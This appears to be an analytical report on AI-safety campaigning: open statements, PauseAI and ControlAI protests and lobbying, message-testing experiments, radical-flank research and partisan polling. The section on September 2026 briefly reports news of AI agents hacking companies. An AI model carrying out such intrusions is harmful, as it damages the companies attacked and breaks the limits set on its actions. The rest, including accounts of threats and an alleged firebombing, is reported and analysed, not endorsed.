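Many researchers and campaigners objected to both statements on the grounds that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination and misinformation. Some suspected that companies preferred to discuss distant dangers because laws against present ones would cost them money. The Future of Life Institute replied that the two concerns were not mutually exclusive, and Hendrycks said much the same.

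The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, some about its immediate harms, and others about its benefits, and they were then asked how concerned they were about different dangers. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. In every group, people were considerably more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

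This is good evidence against the idea that the public can hold only one worry about AI at a time. It is less relevant to AI Now's version of the objection, which concerns policy fights, because parliaments have limited time for debate and ministries have limited staff. Reading a few headlines in a survey is also different from seeing months of news coverage.

Governments' actions give the critics' objection mixed support. Biden's order, issued five months after the extinction statement, covered bias and jobs as well as the most powerful models. In Britain, Sunak warned that humanity could lose control of AI and said in the same speech that he would not rush to regulate. The critics have a fair case there, but his government had chosen light regulation before either statement appeared, so it didn't need the risk of extinction as an excuse. The 2025 decision to drop bias from the British institute's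 work fits the objection better, though a different government made it, and more because of security than extinction.

### Two appeals to a wider public

Six months after the March letter, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that the institute had failed to get a pause but might be succeeding in a longer campaign, because people now found it normal to voice deep fears about AI. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the signatories had lost their credibility with developers by "virtue signaling." The institute's next large appeal focused less on persuading developers.

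In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. This was a far larger demand than the six-month pause proposed in the March 2023 letter, but it set no deadline that could be missed, and its supporters did not have to explain what would happen after a temporary pause. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, who had advised Barack Obama and Biden, and Prince Harry. More than 134,000 people eventually signed, over four times as many as signed the March letter. The heads of the leading AI companies, who had signed the one-sentence statement on AI risk in 2023, did not sign this one.

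*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) followed in March. Membership organizations were prominent among its endorsers, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the AFL-CIO labor federation's technology institute, the Congress of Christian Leaders and an interfaith association. The conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Progressive Democrats of America, PauseAI and ControlAI also signed. In its summary, the Future of Life Institute warns of companies replacing people in more and more roles and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. The summary mentions dignity, liberty and communities, but not extinction.

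| | Extinction statement, 2023 | Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Pro-Human AI Declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main demand | Treat the risk as a global priority | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions are met | Make AI serve people instead of replacing them |
| Whose names carry weight | Scientists and company heads | Scientists, celebrities and figures from left and right | Unions, religious bodies and advocacy groups |
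| Who could act on it | Leaders who wanted to host or lead | Governments able to stop AI companies | Members who vote, strike or write to legislators |

Politicians can ignore a Nobel laureate's warning more safely than they can ignore a teachers' union, which can contact its members before an election. But union leaders can sign a declaration without intending to use that power, and most of their members care more about their jobs than about superintelligence. Leicht's fear that other grievances will take over the cause applies more to the 2026 coalition than to either of the 2023 statements. Public statements still appealed to insiders too, and employees of AI companies issued their own letter in July 2026. No major power has adopted the prohibition that the 2025 signatories asked for.

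## What have AI protests and briefings of legislators achieved?

PauseAI's protests grew from a handful of people to about a thousand by late 2026. By then, more than a hundred British lawmakers had publicly backed ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Neither effort had led to a law or an international agreement that limits how companies train AI. Most of the evidence for smaller achievements comes from the campaigners.

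### How many people came

Only a handful of people took part in PauseAI's first protest, in May 2023. Joseph Miller, who later became director, recalled that only he and the organizer attended the group's first protest in Britain (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*).

On February 28, 2026, PauseAI and several other groups marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. PauseAI's press release (2026) reported more than 300 marchers, and Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* reported about 300 at the peak. Pull the Plug, a new group that helped organize the march, counted 500 over the day, including a discussion afterwards. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer remembers marching with thousands. The figure of 300 is the most reliable because it comes from both a journalist and an organizer with an incentive to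 exaggerate.

| Date | Protest | Turnout | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | PauseAI's first | A handful | PauseAI |
| Summer 2025 | PauseAI, London | A few dozen | A journalist |
| February 2026 | PauseAI, Pull the Plug and others, London | About 300 | PauseAI and a journalist |
| July 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | Low hundreds | A participant |
| November 2026 | PauseAI rally | About 1,000 | A small news site |
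| December 2026 | Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion, London | Hundreds | The same site |

The last two figures come from *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) and are less certain than the February count. Protesters also gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March and outside Downing Street in September. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) describes another September protest, at Dreamforce, a large software conference.

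According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the British branch's protests have doubled in size about every seven months. At that rate, 300 marchers in February would become about 710 by late November, so a rally of 1,000 would be ahead of the trend. But the trend is based on a few protests, and frightening AI news in September may have enlarged the November crowd. The branch hopes for a march of a million people that pushes the prime minister into opening negotiations. Growing from 1,000 to a million would take ten doublings, or until autumn 2032 at the same pace. The branch expects a serious AI accident to bring the crowds sooner.

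Many of the February marchers came for reasons other than a pause. PauseAI's British leaders thought that they and Pull the Plug had brought equal numbers, but one participant estimated from online sign-ups that Pull the Plug had brought three times as many. If that estimate is right, 75 to 150 people came for PauseAI's cause. Transformer found marchers worried about data centers, children and the theft of artists' work. Those it asked had not been following that week's biggest AI story, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The organizers had clearly reached people outside the usual AI policy circles.

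PauseAI has had very little money. Da Rui and Fournes put its total budget from 2023 to mid-2026 at under $600,000. They report that it had groups in more than 15 countries and that about 200 people a month applied to volunteer. The French branch had more than 100 paying members. In mid-2026 PauseAI had enough money to last until October and told donors it needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned. Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025), in *AI in on the march*, estimate that civic groups working on AI safety receive less than 0.1 percent of global AI funding.

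### What the marchers asked for

PauseAI wants a treaty that halts the most advanced general-purpose AI, with inspections and a permanent body to enforce it. Only governments can adopt such a treaty, and several major powers would have to agree. At the February march, PauseAI asked only that the heads of leading AI companies publicly support a pause, which it called a first step toward binding international rules.

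Stop the AI Race, which organized the July march in San Francisco, wants the head of every major AI company to commit to pausing work on frontier models if every other major company in the world credibly does the same. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan 2026) praises this as a clear objective that companies could conceivably meet. Sloan would not have joined a march against AI in general.

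Some AI companies have come close to agreeing to a pause. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that he would support one in principle. The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that it expected the company to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Such statements commit the companies to little, because a single unwilling company anywhere, including in China, releases all the others. They also depend on a reliable way to check that rivals have stopped, which nobody has built. Promises from every company would still help diplomats, because governments could no longer say that their own companies would never agree.

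The planned "Don't Build It" march in Washington has a more ambitious aim, an international treaty banning superintelligence. The campaign grew out of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to the campaign's *March to Stop Superintelligence*, the organizers will schedule the march only after 100,000 people have pledged to come, because they think small marches can send the wrong message. By May 2026 they had 1,056 pledges, about 1 percent of the target. The condition avoids an embarrassing turnout, but it also means that about a thousand committed people have not marched, when a crowd that size would have been one of the largest protests yet about the dangers of advanced AI.

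Other organizers made broader demands. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called on Americans to walk out on October 20, 2026, with partners including the Women's March, National Nurses United and the climate group Sunrise Movement. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invited people to demand regulation and more democratic oversight of AI at the December march in London, but did not ask for a pause. A British minister could satisfy that demand with a domestic law on data centers or misinformation, which would do nothing about the race between countries.

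### Briefing lawmakers

ControlAI's campaign in Britain needed far fewer people. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) credits it to a team of three. Between late 2024 and May 2025, ControlAI briefed more than 70 lawmakers, including members of the House of Lords and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. By early 2026, its statement had 112 signatures. The statement asks the government to keep Labour's 2024 manifesto promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems, so Labour members could sign it without opposing their own party's policy.

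No government bill followed, and PauseAI complained in February 2026 that ministers had not even held a consultation. The clearest result inside Parliament was a debate on AI safety in December 2025, which PauseAI UK proposed. The group sent a memo to every MP beforehand and drafted some of the speeches. But the debate took place in Westminster Hall, a second chamber where MPs debate subjects without voting on laws. PauseAI UK was also seeking an amendment to a cybersecurity bill so that the AI Security Institute would be told about attacks that use AI in new ways. Although PauseAI is best known for protests, this was the kind of modest request that insiders make.

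British ministers negotiate treaties, so campaigners also need support in the cabinet, where companies have much better access. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, AI companies and their allies held more than 530 ministerial-level meetings and outnumbered other voices by almost nine to one.

PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament in Brussels in February 2026, and eight of the parliament's 720 members attended. Saskia Bricmont, a sympathetic legislator, asked there for more public support, and PauseAI did have little at the time. Its largest march, later that month, drew about 300 people, but it was in London, outside the European Union, so Bricmont had little sign that her own voters cared. Within weeks, volunteers who had trained in Brussels founded a branch in Belgium, the country she represents.

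PauseAI's leaders also say that the conference led Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the parliament, to suggest restrictions on developing models beyond certain levels of ability. The British branch gives a quite different account, saying he argued that the existing code of practice could cover AI that companies use internally. Both accounts come from the organization that hosted him.

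The German branch has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, and 152 professors signed its public statement calling on the government to support red lines for AI. As in Britain, the result was a list of names and some press coverage.

PauseAI US, a separate organization with about 30 local groups, brought volunteers from across the country to Washington in 2026 and scheduled meetings with congressional staff for at least 60 of them. The volunteers asked each office to support a global treaty halting frontier AI and to speak publicly about the risk of extinction. As a fallback, they asked for support for the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal that had been stuck in committee for months.

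One volunteer, who works on AI risk professionally, found the meetings hard to judge because congressional staff's job is to be friendly and make people feel heard. Staff did ask serious questions, such as how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether PauseAI talked to the companies. But the volunteer's representatives were all Democrats with little influence over Republican-run committees, and a member of Congress who had planned to attend one meeting was delayed by a vote and could only say hello. The volunteer came away hopeful and planned to follow up, but that is not evidence that anyone changed position.

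### Why worry rarely becomes action

Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, has looked into why so few people march about AI when so many worry about it. In *Where is the AI safety movement?* (Waging Nonviolence, 2025), its director listed five things that movements need: a shared grievance, a shocking event, leaders with a compelling story, resources and a political opening. AI campaigners were short of almost all of them. People enjoyed using chatbots more than they feared them, no AI disaster had yet galvanized the public, and no leader comparable to Greta Thunberg had emerged.

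Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing* describes the study the lab then proposed. Survey experiments would test which harms make people willing to act. Researchers would also compare past campaigns about nuclear power, genetically modified crops and biotechnology to find what the successful ones had in common, and interview 20 to 30 campaign leaders and funders. The total budget was $52,750.

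*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* summarizes a British experiment that the lab reported in March 2026. Researchers randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. They had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick flattering results afterwards. Environmental harm scored highest on their index at 100, job losses scored 58, and human extinction scored lowest at 14. A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the researchers scaled the index to the leading theme, so 14 probably doesn't mean that 14 percent of readers would act. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

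Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People also responded more to harms that were already happening and to harms affecting people they felt responsible for. Fear apparently works differently, because Transformer reported that the lab had found autonomous weapons to be the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat.

Extinction also ranked last in the earlier test in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. The paper suggests that people avoid reminders of death, misjudge exponential growth and struggle to engage with information unrelated to their own lives.

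A petition in one small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a planned data center, at a time when the largest AI safety march drew 300 people. The residents also had the advantage that local officials could refuse the project. No single body can stop superintelligence from being built worldwide, so marchers who want a treaty have a much harder time seeing what their effort would change.

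The events of September 2026 are harder to reconcile with the experiment. According to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026), a researcher at Anthropic had warned of a greater than 10 percent chance of human extinction within a decade. There was also news of AI agents hacking companies. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's campaign within days. A warning about extinction may work much better when it comes from someone inside a leading company and the news makes the danger look immediate. Survey participants who read a description of the same risk have neither of these reasons to believe it.

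Signing up is much easier than marching, however. If 20,000 people signed up, the low end of "tens of thousands", then the November rally drew only one in twenty of them, even if everyone there was a new supporter. The December march, which focused on present harms such as data centers, seems to have drawn fewer people than PauseAI's rally two weeks before. This also fits poorly with the experiment, though different groups organized the two events and the counts are rough.

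Social Change Lab has ties to the movements it studies. Its founder worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion, and its funders include the Climate Emergency Fund. These ties are a good reason for other researchers to repeat the test with their own wording, though they don't invalidate a result favoring environmental messages, particularly one from a preregistered trial.

### What campaigners can take credit for

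PauseAI's strongest case for its influence involves a company, Google DeepMind. In August 2025, PauseAI's British branch published an open letter, signed by about 60 politicians, accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments. TIME's article about the letter established that the company had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI points out this sequence but doesn't quite claim to have caused the change.

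The letter probably made it more awkward for Google to skip the institute again. But companies also have their own reasons to let a respected institute test their models, and one release is too little evidence to separate these explanations. The letter also asked the company only to keep an existing promise, which is much easier to win than a new limit. Because it combined politicians' names, volunteers' persistence and a large magazine's interest, it is weak evidence of whether private persuasion or public pressure works better.

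The British government's response in September 2026 is weaker evidence that protest works. On the day PauseAI demonstrated outside Downing Street, Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, said the government should "heed the warnings" about AI from people at the forefront of developing it, and was ready to work with other countries. The protesters may have helped keep the story in the news, but the researchers had more influence on what she said.

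ControlAI has a much stronger claim to have caused lawmakers to sign its statement, because by Alfour's account few lawmakers knew of the danger beforehand. But the signatories have not yet faced a vote in which supporting the statement would mean giving up something else they want.

Campaigners' reports on their own events also need some caution. After the London march in February, participants discussed in small groups what should happen to AI. Da Rui and Fournes say that people who had come because of present harms ended up calling for a pause of their own accord. Another participant recalls that extinction came first in a long list of concerns, and that everyone at one table could agree that people should be able to hide the AI button in WhatsApp. Both accounts may be honest, since neither side heard every table.

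ControlAI could produce better evidence fairly cheaply by choosing at random which lawmakers to approach first, then comparing their records with those of lawmakers it has not yet approached. The comparison would have to cover votes and speeches as well as signatures, because the climate strikes affected British MPs' tweets but had no detectable effect on their speeches.

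## Does disruptive protest help or harm a cause?

PauseAI's marches have been lawful, and the group wants to keep them that way. Other opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike or occupied an office, and two men who had spent time in these circles are suspected of threatening or attacking OpenAI. Sociologists call the more confrontational part of a movement its radical flank, and they have argued for about forty years over whether it helps or harms the rest of the movement.

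Disruptive protest could help a cause because a group that asks for a meeting looks reasonable beside one that blocks the road. It could also harm moderates if people decide that the whole movement is fanatical. Studies appear to support both ideas, largely because researchers have measured different things. A protest can draw attention to an issue, make people dislike the protesters, raise support for a moderate group and leave opinion on the policy unchanged, all at once.

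### What experiments find

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments with a total of 3,399 people, by Psyciencia's count. People who read about protesters blocking highways or vandalizing property supported the movement less than people who read about milder protests. This held for both left-wing and right-wing causes, including animal rights and opposition to abortion. In five of the six experiments, the extreme protests also lowered support for the cause itself. Readers thought the extreme actions were immoral and identified less with the protesters.

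*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested how one group's extreme protest affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. Participants read about a group that either marched peacefully or did something extreme, and then everyone read the same description of a moderate group. In the first experiment, with 1,116 people, the extreme animal rights group blocked traffic and poured blood and entrails over meat trucks. Support for the moderates was 5.25 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.01 when the other group marched peacefully. In the second, with 1,656 people, the extreme climate group damaged oil companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. Support for the moderates was 73 out of 100, compared with 69 when the other group marched peacefully.

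The moderates' gains were small, and the extreme group lost support. In the animal rights experiment it lost almost a full point, about four times what the moderates gained. Support for the movement's wider aims did not measurably change in either experiment.

Tactics mattered much more than demands. The moderates benefited no more when the climate group wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year than when it wanted to phase them out of cars and buildings over fifteen years. So a group that demands a permanent ban on AI probably does little for the standing of one that wants a pause, unless the two groups also use different tactics.

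These experiments favor a contrast between the two groups, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge, because participants read about them in quick succession. Someone who sees vandalism on the news and meets a moderate campaigner two months later may remember only that climate activists break things.

A larger experiment found no benefit for moderates. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports results from a representative sample of 8,001 French people, some of whom read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a transport blockade or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the less people supported the group, wanted to join the climate movement or favored policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies.

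Other studies have found that disruption made people dislike the protesters, but found no harm to the cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports this result from 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, and Joly reports much the same from a German experiment on obstruction. The French sample was more than ten times as large as the Australian and British samples combined, so it could detect a loss of support that they would miss. Disruption probably reduces support for the policy slightly, at least among people who read a short description of a protest.

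James Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that experiments make everyone pay attention, while in real life disruptive protests get far more coverage than others. Suppose a million people hear about a march and it wins over 2 in every 100, or 20,000. If 20 million hear about a blockade, it can win over only 1 in 200 and still gain 100,000. But if the blockade puts off 1 in 200, the cause loses 100,000 supporters. In the French experiment, the extreme actions left people less supportive than the control group. More coverage therefore helps only if it does something other than persuade, such as forcing politicians to take a position.

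### Just Stop Oil

Two British climate groups used disruptive protest. Insulate Britain blocked major roads in 2021 to demand government-funded home insulation. Just Stop Oil, founded in 2022, demanded an end to new licenses for oil and gas extraction. Its members threw soup at the glass over a Van Gogh painting and disrupted sporting events. For a week in November 2022, they climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London.

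Social Change Lab, which Ozden founded, had YouGov survey the same 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil's M25 protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown most also tended to have warmed most to Friends of the Earth. But a UN climate conference overlapped with the protests and could have raised support for any environmental group. Even if greater awareness of Just Stop Oil did increase support for Friends of the Earth, the survey's estimates suggest that it accounts for about a third of the rise. Support for climate policies rose too, but no more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil than among others.

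*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) followed the group for three years. British newspapers mentioned it far more often than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth. Only 16 percent of the public viewed it favorably, yet worry about climate change stayed about as high as before. In an unrepresentative survey of 250 people, 83 percent had heard of the group, but only 17 people could say roughly what it wanted. That lack of understanding should worry AI campaigners, whose demands are harder to explain than a ban on new oil licenses.

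Just Stop Oil helped push new oil and gas licenses onto the political agenda. Articles that mentioned oil or gas licenses rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, after coverage of the protests surged. Both main parties took clear positions, but the Conservative government used the protesters' unpopularity to defend new licenses, and one minister called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil." Between May and July, public opinion moved against a ban, mainly among Conservative voters. It had moved back by February 2025, and Just Stop Oil ended its disruptive protests the next month, saying it had won. Labour, by then in government, opposed new licenses, but Berglund and colleagues think it is impossible to say whether any party would have chosen differently without the protests.

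In July 2024 a court sentenced five Just Stop Oil activists to between four and five years in prison. Berglund and colleagues found that only 29 percent of people favored prison for nonviolent disruption in general, but in a later poll a majority approved of the sentences given to the group's members. Ministers had also cited the group to justify Britain's new protest laws, which apply to all protesters.

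### When protest turns violent

The best evidence on violence comes from a much larger conflict, the Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) compared counties within 100 miles of a protest with similar counties farther away. The Democrats, who had become the party of civil rights, gained 1.6 to 2.5 percent in presidential elections near peaceful protests. In the main comparisons, they lost 2.2 to 5.4 points near protests in which the protesters used violence.

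Wasow also used rainfall, as later researchers did for the climate strikes, to estimate the effect of the 137 violent protests that followed the assassination of Martin Luther King in April 1968. By this method, violent protests lowered the Democratic vote by 5.6 to 7.9 points in counties that were at least 90 percent white, while simpler comparisons gave a drop of less than 2 points. Rain earlier or later that April, when there was little violence, had no clear relation to the vote, which supports the method.

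The Democrat Hubert Humphrey beat Richard Nixon in about three-quarters of 10,000 simulated elections without that violence. The simulations assume that every vote Humphrey lost went to Nixon, although George Wallace was also running and appealed to many of the same angry voters. The estimate of how the violence affected the vote is therefore more reliable than the claim about who would have won. The political scientist Ryan Enos warned in Stanford Social Innovation Review that the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent ones and took place when racial tension was near its peak.

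Riots in the 1960s kept the public's attention but shifted it from civil rights to crime and disorder. In mid-1963, at the height of peaceful protest, 48 percent of Americans named civil rights as the country's most important problem. In August 1967, after several summers of riots, 41 percent named crime and disorder. Violence against peaceful protesters brought them more coverage without turning it against them, and civil rights leaders chose Birmingham and Selma partly because they expected the local police to overreact. AI protesters are unlikely to benefit in this way, because guards and police usually remove them without much force.

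| Evidence | Attention | The protesters | Moderate groups | The policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues, disruption | Held equal | Lost support | Not tested | Lost support in five of six experiments |
| Simpson and colleagues, disruption and violence | Held equal | Lost support | Gained slightly | No change |
| French experiment, disruption and damage | Held equal | Lost support | No gain | Lost support |
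| Just Stop Oil | Very high | 16% favorable | Probably gained slightly | No lasting change |
| Wasow, peaceful protest | High, on civil rights | Not measured | Not measured | Friendlier party gained votes |
| Wasow, violent protest | High, on disorder | Not measured | Not measured | Friendlier party lost votes |

In the last column, peaceful protest gained votes and violent protest lost them. But violence by one group doesn't always reduce support for moderate groups. In a British experiment in *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024), support for a peaceful student group rose when another group harassed people and injured a security guard. In the paper's American experiment, the moderates gained nothing and the violent group lost support. The paper also cites research finding that a riot in Barcelona reduced support for the movement behind it, and that Green parties lost votes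 near acts of environmental sabotage. A moderate group can therefore become more popular while the law it wants becomes harder to pass.

### Hunger strikes, a lockdown and a firebomb

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. Two other activists stopped eating outside Google DeepMind's office in London. They wanted its head, Demis Hassabis, to say the company would halt work on frontier models if all its rivals did. Hassabis has since said he would support a pause in principle, but there is no sign that the strike prompted this. A hunger strike harms nobody except the striker, so the experiments on blockades and vandalism are a poor guide to how people see it.

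Stop AI grew out of a dispute over tactics within PauseAI. Reichstadter and his co-founder were members who wanted to commit civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. Stop AI then protested at OpenAI's offices, and the police arrested Reichstadter.

On November 21, 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors. *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* quoted an internal message saying that someone from Stop AI had expressed interest in "causing physical harm to OpenAI employees." Callers had told the police that one of the group's co-founders was threatening to murder people at OpenAI. He had allegedly assaulted one of Stop AI's leaders during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Futurism's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat* reported that Stop AI distanced itself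 from him and said it was committed to nonviolence. He was still missing in April 2026.

On April 10, 2026, someone tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, who is also accused of trying to break the glass doors of the company's headquarters and threatening to burn the building. He had joined PauseAI's public chat server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, including one in December that said it was "time to actually act." PauseAI condemned the attack and said that he had never been a member and that none of his messages explicitly called for violence.

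Nobody seems to have published a poll comparing opinion just before and just after the attack. PauseAI's protests kept growing that year, so people were still joining, though the attack may have kept some away. Officials appear to have treated it as a crime by one person rather than as a reason to restrict campaigners. In July a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

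Less extreme confrontation has continued. In August 2026, thirteen students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours until police removed them (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). The French experiment, which included an office occupation, suggests that such an action loses some public support, though less than a transport blockade or sabotage.

### How groups try to limit the risk

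PauseAI forbids violence and lawbreaking, vets its volunteers and tightly controls its message. Stop AI removed both of its founders in 2025. The man later accused of the firebombing asked on Stop AI's public forum whether talking about violence would get him banned. The group told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. These rules protect a group's reputation and may keep members from encouraging one another toward violence, but they can't do much about a stranger who reads a public forum and then leaves.

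Condemning violence is right, and it may also help moderate groups. *They're going too far* reports an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults in which a radical flank raised support for a moderate climate group only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals. Simpson and colleagues warn that opponents can undo the benefit by persuading the public that the groups are really the same. PauseAI and Stop AI are easy to confuse because their names are similar and Stop AI's founders came from PauseAI.

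Some critics think the message itself is the problem. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalize anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* makes a similar argument about the missing Stop AI founder, who believed that OpenAI was going to kill everyone and that this justified almost anything he did.

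Such beliefs plausibly contributed to both cases, and campaigners who tell people that time is running out should expect a few to take it as justifying any action. But the idea would stay in public life even if PauseAI dropped it, because leading scientists and the heads of the largest AI companies have endorsed the warning too. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, argues that ignoring people's concerns about AI can also push some toward violence. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thinks peaceful protest matters more after the attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do." Neither side has much evidence, since so few people have turned to violence.

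The clearest harm so far has been to efforts to persuade legislators. Elmore was flying to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the firebombing happened. She faced questions about the attack when she landed, and spent the following days alternating between lobbying and denying any connection to the suspect.

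## Does public campaigning divide voters by party?

A campaign for limits on AI can fail if voters come to see it as one party's cause. In an evenly divided US Senate, a treaty needs at least 17 votes from whichever party likes it less. Democrats and Republicans felt much the same about AI in mid-2025. By September 2026 they still shared many fears but disagreed more about whether the country should slow down on AI.

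### How an issue becomes partisan

When leaders take a public position, they can push voters who distrust them away from it as well as draw voters who trust them toward it. Voters therefore divide by party only if leaders disagree and news coverage makes voters aware of the disagreement.

National averages can hide a growing divide between the parties. Suppose 60 percent of each party favors a cap on AI training, and a few years later 80 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans do. If the parties are the same size, overall support is still 60 percent. But a Republican senator who could once have safely backed the cap would now be opposing most of the voters who choose the party's nominee.

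Campaigners might divide voters by party if they look like they belong to one side, for instance by marching with its allies or adding its other causes to their list. Party leaders might also divide voters by taking a position, whatever the campaigners look like. If campaigners create the split, the other party's voters should turn against the cause wherever they see the campaign, even if no leader has spoken. If leaders create it, those voters should turn after leaders speak, and the ones who follow politics closely should turn furthest because they hear the signals first. Both can happen together, because a large campaign gives politicians a reason to take sides.

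### How climate change split the parties

Republicans and Democrats once agreed about the environment. *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, by Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, traces how that changed. In the mid-to-late 1970s, Democrats were about 10 points more likely than Republicans to tell pollsters that the government spent too little on the environment. The gap closed during the 1980s, but Republican support then fell for two decades while Democratic support stayed roughly constant. Gallup's polling shows a party gap of 15 points in 1997 and more than 50 in 2021.

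Heninger doesn't think conservative ideas made a partisan divide over the environment inevitable, since Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher both supported the Montreal Protocol. In a 2021 survey of 17 rich countries, seven, including Britain, France and South Korea, had no significant gap between left and right on climate change. The American gap was almost twice as large as any other.

In his account, the split began with alliances. Al Gore, then a Democratic congressman, led hearings in the 1980s against Reagan's cuts to climate research, and scientists and environmental groups grew close to Democrats like him. In 1993 Bill Clinton's administration proposed a broad energy tax, which was very unpopular, and some members of Congress who had supported it suffered in the 1994 elections. Fossil fuel and manufacturing companies had formed a lobbying coalition in 1989 and found allies in conservative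 think tanks, though the think tanks published little climate-skeptical material until 1996 or 1997.

In 1997 the Clinton administration ran a media campaign to win support for the Kyoto Protocol. Surveys before and after it showed that people became more aware of climate change. The share who wanted the government to act didn't change, because strong Democrats moved toward the administration's position and strong Republicans moved away from it. This is good evidence that a public campaign can divide voters by party, but a president and his vice president led this one, so the result may not apply to campaigns led by people outside party politics.

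Heninger argues that environmentalists neglected to court Republicans in the early 1990s, when many were still receptive. *A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan* objects that he documents the choices of Gore and Clinton much better than those of the movement, and never works out what would have happened if the movement had acted differently. The reviewer suggests that a partisan split was inevitable once policies threatened the profits of companies strong enough to win over a party. The timing fits this explanation, but Britain also had large oil companies, and its voters did not split by party. Perhaps such threats divide voters only where companies can spend as freely on elections as they can in the United States.

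Other research also points to politicians. *Party Cues in the News*, by the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, found that American news coverage of climate change carried more messages from Democratic politicians than from Republican ones. Doubts among Republican voters tended to follow the Democratic messages, perhaps because these voters were reacting against politicians they disliked. Michael Tesler put more weight on conservative leaders. He found that the conservatives who paid the most attention to political news were the most likely to doubt climate change, while doubts about evolution, which politicians argue about much less, were more closely tied to religion.

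These studies differ on which party's leaders mattered more, but neither attributes a large role to marchers. That is consistent with Bugden's experiment, in which descriptions of peaceful climate marches left Republicans' support unchanged. Campaigners probably affect how voters divide by party mostly through the politicians who become the public face of their cause.

### What the polls on AI show

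Repeated polls are needed to show that the parties are moving apart, because a single poll can show only that they disagree. Ideally, each poll would use the same question and the same kind of sample. Several of the best comparisons on AI don't meet that standard.

Republicans and Democrats started with similar levels of concern about AI. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports a June 2025 Pew survey in which 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Republicans had been more worried than Democrats since 2021.

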